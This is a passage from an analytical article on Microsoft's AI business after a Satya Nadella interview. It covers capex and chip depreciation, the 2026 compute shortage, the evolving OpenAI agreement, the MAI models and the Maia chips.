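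For the fiscal year to June 2027, Microsoft expects capex to grow, operating margins to fall by less than a percentage point and free cash flow to stay positive. Free cash flow could still fall very far from $67 billion without turning negative. It was $18.6 billion in the first quarter of that year, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Patel's prediction came true for Meta, whose quarterly free cash flow had turned negative, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

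When the conversation turned to AGI timelines, Nadella split the spending into two parts. He said computing power for research is an R&D expense, which the company should increase perhaps tenfold every 16 months or two years, well before that becomes conventional wisdom. The rest, he said, "is all demand driven." A company may build ahead of its customers, in his view, but only with a plan for demand that "doesn't go completely off kilter".

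Under this rule, only Microsoft's research budget depends on when AGI will arrive. The company must still forecast demand, because a data center takes years to plan and build, and its 2024 forecast turned out too low. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say it underestimated how much computing power companies such as Meta would want to rent.

Asked about labs that were projecting $100 billion in revenue for 2027 or 2028, Nadella said an independent lab has to "put some numbers out there" to raise the money that pays for its computers. He thought it was good that somebody would take that risk, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had performed well so far. Microsoft had a financial interest in these forecasts, because some of the money the labs raise on them goes to Azure. By May 2026, Anthropic alone had reached $44 billion in annualized revenue, which made the forecasts look more plausible.

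Nadella's other defense was that software gets more out of the hardware. He said Microsoft was now "a capital-intensive business and a knowledge-intensive business", and had to use its knowledge to improve the return on its capital. For a given family of GPT models, he said, better software had raised tokens per dollar and per watt by five or ten times, and in some cases perhaps forty. Software also lets Microsoft evict one job from a machine and schedule another, so that expensive chips don't sit idle. In his view, this software separates a hyperscaler from an old-fashioned hosting company.

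Later results support the direction of the claim, but not the factor of forty. In July 2026 Nadella said Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since January, and Hood said efficiency gains had helped Azure grow faster than expected because customers immediately bought the freed capacity. Such gains reduce the number of chips needed for a given job, but they don't protect the value of chips already bought, because each new generation of hardware also makes tokens much cheaper.

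### How long a chip lasts

Dwarkesh Patel said that equipment which depreciates over five or six years makes up 75% of the cost of a data center, so a data center's profitability depends heavily on whether that equipment lasts that long. Suppose a company pays $60 billion for chips that bring in $25 billion a year, and spends another $5 billion a year on power and staff. If it assumes the chips will last six years, it charges $10 billion of depreciation a year and reports an annual profit of $10 billion. If it assumes three years, it charges $20 billion a year and reports no profit. The cash flow is the same in both cases. But if the chips are worthless after three years, the company that assumed six has reported $30 billion in profit that it never made, and must then write off $30 billion.

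In 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of stretching the assumed life of their equipment. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, he said they had raised it from between three and five years in 2020 to five or six, while Nvidia was releasing new products every two or three.

They reply that a chip keeps working after its successor appears. IBM's Summit supercomputer ran for six and a half years, and Amazon was still renting out Nvidia's V100 eight years after it began shipping. Once the purchase price is paid, an H100 costs $0.30–0.40 an hour to run, so it is worth keeping as long as somebody will pay more than that to rent it.

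This answers the claim about wear, but the same report also describes evidence against its own case. Some hyperscalers, it says, have removed V100s, A100s and even older H100s that were still earning money, because newer chips would earn more from the same power and floor space. When power is scarce, a chip's useful life can end well before it breaks. The report suggests that a fungible fleet may help, since Azure could keep old chips on less demanding work for companies that also buy its databases, but says it is unclear how many will.

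In July 2026, Microsoft extended the life it assumes for its buildings in its accounts from 15 to 25 years, but made no such change for its chips. Hood expected little effect on profit in the coming year. The effect on capex is larger, because more of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which capex excludes. For that reason alone, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, while its investment plans stayed the same.

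### The shortage of 2026

In January 2026 Azure's results fell just short of expectations after Microsoft gave more of its computing power to its own research and applications. In June, Stratechery asked Nadella about that choice and whether he had underinvested. "Not really," he said. He said cloud customers, Microsoft's own applications and its research were competing for the same machines. He wanted discipline in all three, and said the labs would build more of their own capacity over time.

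He also said that Microsoft was "supply-constrained" and had stopped selling raw GPUs to some new AI labs. He called such sales "easy money", a quick way to raise Azure's revenue that would hurt business customers who had trusted Microsoft for longer. But he added, "I wish I could add more Neolabs on Azure, we just cannot." It's hard to reconcile that wish with his denial that he had underinvested. The slowdown of 2024 is probably part of the reason Microsoft lacked the machines to serve these labs, though not all of the disputed 3.5 gigawatts would have been ready by June, since the forecast was for 2028.

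In August, Patel's firm estimated the value of the missing capacity. In *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) put Microsoft's income from renting computers to OpenAI at about $14 billion a year per gigawatt. They calculated that a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 systems could earn over $100 billion a year if its owner sold tokens from a leading model at the normal price. Microsoft could sell tokens from OpenAI's models without having paid to train them.

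The higher figure comes from a simulation of coding agents and is what a gigawatt would earn if everything it could produce were sold. At that rate, less than half a gigawatt would have earned all of Anthropic's revenue in May. Labs also need machines for training, some machines sit idle in quiet hours, and prices would presumably fall if every hyperscaler tried to sell this many tokens. But even a quarter of the estimate would be well above $14 billion.

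SemiAnalysis had criticized Microsoft for passing up OpenAI's business. Nine months later, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that the OpenAI business Microsoft accepted had left it short of computing power for Copilot and for Foundry, its service for selling access to models. Their account supports Nadella's view that renting to one large lab is a poor use of a data center. It also strengthens Patel's question about why Nadella hadn't built the capacity for Microsoft's own use. At the rental rate alone, 3.5 gigawatts would bring in $49 billion a year.

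Microsoft's results for July to September 2026 were nevertheless strong. According to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, Azure's revenue grew 48%, compared with the 40% that CIO Dive reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, $33.17 billion. Capex was $45.2 billion, up from nearly $35 billion a year earlier. In July the company had expected over $50 billion, and Hood said the lower figure partly reflected delays in capacity from outside suppliers. Demand still exceeded supply, so Azure's growth mostly reflected how quickly Microsoft added capacity and doesn't show whether the company should have started building sooner.

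On the October call, Nadella held to his view that selling a lot of capacity to four customers and showing a few quarters of growth is "not a business, as far as I'm concerned", Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. He would still take large deals "as long as the pricing is right". Under one such deal, Herrera reports, Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the machines.

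Microsoft has changed course on how much to build. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that in the first seven months of 2026 it contracted for over 10 gigawatts, nearly three times what it had paused, at a cost of about $300 billion. Most of this capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028, so it will do little to relieve the current shortage.

In July an analyst asked what would happen if the industry had overbuilt. Hood replied that about two thirds of Microsoft's capex went on chips and other short-lived equipment, which it could stop ordering. Nadella said everyone was reading a book called *1873*, named after the year a railroad construction boom ended in a financial panic, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad". Hood's answer works for chips that Microsoft has yet to order, but less well for the new contracts, which Ontiveros and colleagues describe as binding.

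## What the OpenAI agreement gave Microsoft, and how it changed

Microsoft's new agreement with OpenAI was two weeks old when the interview came out. It replaced the terms of a contract running through 2030, which Microsoft had described in January 2025. Under those terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), including its models and infrastructure, in products such as Copilot. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, ran only on Azure. Each company paid the other a share of its revenue from the models. As of that January, Microsoft was no longer the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity, but it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going elsewhere.

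### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI was reorganizing its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Microsoft supported the change and held about 27% of the company afterward. OpenAI (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion for OpenAI. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's share would have been 32.5%.

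OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, in line with Nadella's wish not to host just one company. In return for more freedom, OpenAI extended Microsoft's license to its models and products through 2032. The license now included models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".

Microsoft's access to research methods, the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its models, would end earlier, in 2030 or when a panel of experts verified AGI, whichever came first. The same limit applied to models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use, which could matter a great deal if OpenAI kept its best model to itself. It did not apply to the weights and architecture of other models, the code for running and fine-tuning them, or data center hardware and software.

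Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power. OpenAI gave no figure but described the limit as significantly larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft was expanding its training capacity so quickly that even a generous limit might have constrained it within a few years.

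The expert panel was new. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but the panel had to verify the declaration before it had any effect. Verification would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's access to research methods, and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP and to hosting OpenAI's API. Microsoft would have kept its license to models and products until 2032.

All three changes would have favored OpenAI, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early. The panel protected Microsoft against that, but how well would depend on who its members were and how they defined AGI. OpenAI's announcement included neither detail. Nadella had reason to care about the definition, because in February he had dismissed companies' own AGI milestones as benchmark hacking.

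### Stateless calls and the Salesforce example

Nadella's description of the agreement was broader than the published terms in two places. When Dylan Patel asked how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip program, Nadella said "All of it," and he agreed that consumer hardware was the only IP Microsoft didn't have. That was accurate in November 2025, but it left out that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's research methods at least two years before it lost access to the models. Microsoft would need those methods to build a successor to the models.

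The other difference was in what OpenAI could run outside Azure. In an interview a few days earlier, Nadella had said that Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's "stateless" API calls. In a stateless call, a program sends text to a model and gets text back, but the API doesn't carry the exchange over to the next call, so the program has to resend any earlier text that the next request depends on. ChatGPT, by contrast, stores its users' conversations.

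Dwarkesh Patel asked what this exclusivity would be worth, since Nadella had just argued that serious AI applications need memory, databases and storage. Nadella answered that OpenAI has two businesses. It can run ChatGPT, a finished product, anywhere, but the API that other developers build on has to run on Azure.

Dylan Patel then gave the example of Salesforce training a model with OpenAI and running it on Amazon's cloud without going through the API. Nadella said that "any custom agreement like that" would have to come to Azure, apart from a few exceptions such as the US government. Under the published terms, API products that OpenAI develops with other companies are exclusive to Azure, but non-API products can run on any cloud. Patel's example didn't use the API, so on a plain reading the terms would have allowed it to run on Amazon's cloud.

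Nadella could still have been right if the contract defines an API product broadly. A Salesforce assistant might store information about every customer and look like a finished product to its users, yet send a stateless request to OpenAI's model each time it wrote a reply. Under a broad definition, that request has to go to Azure. But if the contract classifies the finished product rather than each request, OpenAI and a partner could add memory and tools to a model and run the resulting product on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's exclusivity would then have covered less and less of the market as customers moved from simple calls to agents.

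### The Amazon deal and the April amendment

A real case arose in February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said that any stateless calls from a collaboration with another company, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. This partly supports Nadella's answer about Salesforce, because those calls stay on Azure whoever the partner is. But the companies also said that their agreement had always allowed for partnerships like Amazon's, and they didn't promise that calls that keep a memory would run on Azure. Microsoft would earn money in either case, because its revenue share included OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers.

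The statement settled the matter only briefly. Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious* puts the Amazon deal at $50 billion and cites March reports that Microsoft was considering legal action over it. In a leaked April memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are" and called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering".

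Within days of the leak, Microsoft announced an amended agreement. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, although they will normally come to Azure first. Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its own revenue as before through 2030, regardless of its technical progress, up to a cap not stated in the announcement.

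The amendment made the stateless API question irrelevant. On the day of the interview, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Azure would provide all the computing for OpenAI's API through 2032, whether customers bought access from OpenAI or from Microsoft. That exclusivity ended less than six months later. They stated the 2032 date too firmly even under the October terms, because a verified AGI would have ended the arrangement sooner.

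AGI also lost most of its legal importance. Microsoft no longer had exclusive rights to lose, and OpenAI's payments no longer depended on the panel. Only Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods might still end early, and Microsoft's announcement mentions neither those methods nor the panel.

Windows Central treated the amendment as the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, which each earlier revision had already weakened. On this reading, Microsoft lost something no other cloud could offer. A company that keeps its data with Amazon can now build on OpenAI's models without using Azure, and OpenAI has limited what it owes Microsoft.

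The case that Microsoft gained is mostly financial. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, and a panel can't end OpenAI's payments to it early by verifying AGI. It can still put OpenAI's models into its own products without paying OpenAI per token. GitHub Copilot illustrates the value of this. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Microsoft added Anthropic's models to it in early 2025 "at great expense to its margins", because Anthropic earns a gross margin of 50–60% on the tokens Microsoft buys.

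As a shareholder, Microsoft also benefits when OpenAI sells more through Amazon. "So every day OpenAI does well, Microsoft does well," Nadella told Stratechery in June. He also spoke of OpenAI as a company that might go public and be worth a trillion dollars. At that valuation, a 27% stake would be worth $270 billion, although new funding since October will have reduced Microsoft's percentage.

Losing exclusivity probably cost Microsoft little in 2026, when Azure already had more demand than it could serve. It could cost more once the capacity Microsoft has ordered for 2027 and 2028 arrives and Microsoft needs customers for it.

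The revenue share is harder to judge. Under the October announcement, it would continue until the panel verified AGI, with no cap and no other end date, though Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to stop between 2030 and 2032. Microsoft may have given up some later payments if AGI comes late, and it gains from this term only if the panel would have verified AGI before 2030. Nadella expected AI to change the economy slowly, so it is surprising that he would insure against such an early date. But ending Microsoft's own payments may have been worth more to him than anything OpenAI would have paid after 2030.

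### Microsoft's own models

Dylan Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do in seven years, when it no longer had access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already training its own models, under the name MAI, but Dwarkesh Patel said the latest text model ranked only 36th on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. He wondered why it ranked so low when Microsoft could copy OpenAI's code or distill its models (train its own model on their output).

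Nadella replied that the model had entered the ranking at about 13th and was very small, trained on only about 15,000 H100 chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the same number of chips but call the model large. The cluster was small for Microsoft, whose Atlanta site had about 25 times as much computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. Nadella took the result as a sign of what his team could do with more computing power. But other labs were also adding it, so MAI would have to grow faster than they did to catch up.

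Nadella had deliberately held back because Microsoft could use the GPT models, and he did not want to spend computing power on work that was "just duplicative". Microsoft AI (MAI) would make models that were cheaper or faster for particular products, such as an image model that ranked ninth in its category and was used in Copilot. Its researchers would also prepare for later breakthroughs. The October agreement allowed Microsoft to say openly that it was building a "superintelligence team". Nadella named several of its recruits, including Mustafa Suleyman, who runs MAI, and Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Google's Gemini 2.5.

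Dylan Patel doubted that Microsoft could buy its way into the top five whenever it chose. He said that Meta had spent over $20 billion on talent, and that Anthropic and Meta had each hired whole teams away from Google. Nadella pointed to the people he had hired, and said Microsoft's products could also use other labs' models, as GitHub Copilot did with Anthropic's. Using those models would keep the products competitive, but Microsoft would be paying another company's margin, which the OpenAI license lets it avoid.

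Researchers learn to train the largest models partly by training them, so a team that avoids duplication by leaving this work to OpenAI until 2032 will have had less practice when it needs the skill most. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought Microsoft was already preparing to change course, and expected its spending on computing for MAI to reach nearly $16 billion a year within a few years.

By June 2026 Microsoft had released seven new MAI models. Nadella told Stratechery that his team had built them from the ground up with "clean lineage", so that Microsoft could license them to businesses to train further on their own data. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that only MAI models allow such deep customization. But he also said that some of the performance gains came from OpenAI's IP, through a form of distillation at the very end of the process. Unless Microsoft keeps the distilled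 versions separate from the ones it licenses, it's hard to see how the licensed models' lineage is entirely clean, or how they could have performed as well without OpenAI.

Nadella said Microsoft had five years of access left, although a license through 2032 had more than six years left. Asked whether MAI models would eventually compete fully with the best general models, he answered, "They are," but then argued that every company will need its own models, without comparing MAI with its rivals. Later, discussing how to cut costs, he said that in a demonstration with the food and farming company Land O'Lakes, a model with 5 billion parameters got the same result as one with 500 billion. That is a good reason to use a small model on a job the customer already understands, but it doesn't show that MAI could replace OpenAI's best model on unfamiliar work. Nadella said in the same interview that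 the version of Copilot Cowork he was using ran mostly on GPT by default.

In September Microsoft published a code of conduct for the MAI models. Lu Hanzhi (陆涵之, 2026) describes it in *微软最新财报出炉*, a Chinese article on Microsoft's October results. Under the code, the models must not resist or evade human control, set goals of their own, or go beyond what the user or operator could reasonably want. These rules match Nadella's argument that powerful systems should act only on authority delegated by a person.

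### Maia and OpenAI's chip designs

Microsoft designs its own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, which Dwarkesh Patel put at 75%. Equipment makes up three quarters of a data center's cost, so Nvidia's gross profit could be as much as 56% of the total.

Dylan Patel said Google was on course to make five to seven million of its own chips and Amazon three to five million, while Microsoft's orders were far below that. In a report, his firm ranked Microsoft last among the hyperscalers in custom chips and said the company was "not even trying to catch up". Microsoft had shown its first AI chip, Maia 100, in late 2023, but never made it in large numbers or used it for production work. Its engineers had designed it before the generative AI boom, and it could not move data in and out of memory fast enough to run the new models well.

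Nadella said the main competitor to any new chip is Nvidia's previous generation, which a company already owns and which runs every model. A company with its own chip needs its own model to keep the chip in use, or it has to subsidize demand. He therefore wanted to design Maia and the MAI models together. Microsoft could also draw on OpenAI's chip program, which it had helped start by giving OpenAI some of its IP. Microsoft would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI and then extend them for its own use. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought OpenAI's chips looked much better than Maia and that Microsoft might end up using them to run OpenAI's models.

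A year later Microsoft was giving priority to its own chips. In January 2026 it introduced Maia 200, an inference chip that can work in clusters of up to 6,144, and said its superintelligence team's models would use it (Microsoft, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, engineers got from the first working chip to the first rack in a data center in less than half the time comparable programs took.

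On 12 October Microsoft announced a successor, Maia 300, for 2027. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that Maia will become the main hardware for running AI across Microsoft's products, on a scale of several gigawatts. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) says the plan could involve more than a million chips in 2027. A million in one year would make Maia more than a token effort, though Microsoft would still be behind the totals Dylan Patel gave for Google and Amazon.

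Microsoft's efficiency figures need more explanation. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as much output per watt as leading GPU systems on certain Teams and Copilot features, and that Maia 300 produces more than twice as much as Maia 200. Together, these figures would give Maia 300 over three times the output per watt of the leading systems, yet Microsoft claims an advantage of only 40%. The comparisons must use different workloads or different rival chips. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) notes that outside engineers have also questioned the claim for Maia 300.

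Maia already runs OpenAI's models, MAI models and open-weight ones, so the chips will still be useful if Microsoft loses access to OpenAI's models after 2032. But they are meant to lower the cost of inference, and MAI will also need enormous computing power for training, where Nvidia still has very little competition. Microsoft may also be able to keep using OpenAI's chip designs. The October 2025 terms preserved its rights to data center hardware and set no separate end date for them, and in the April announcement the two companies said they were still working together on new chips.
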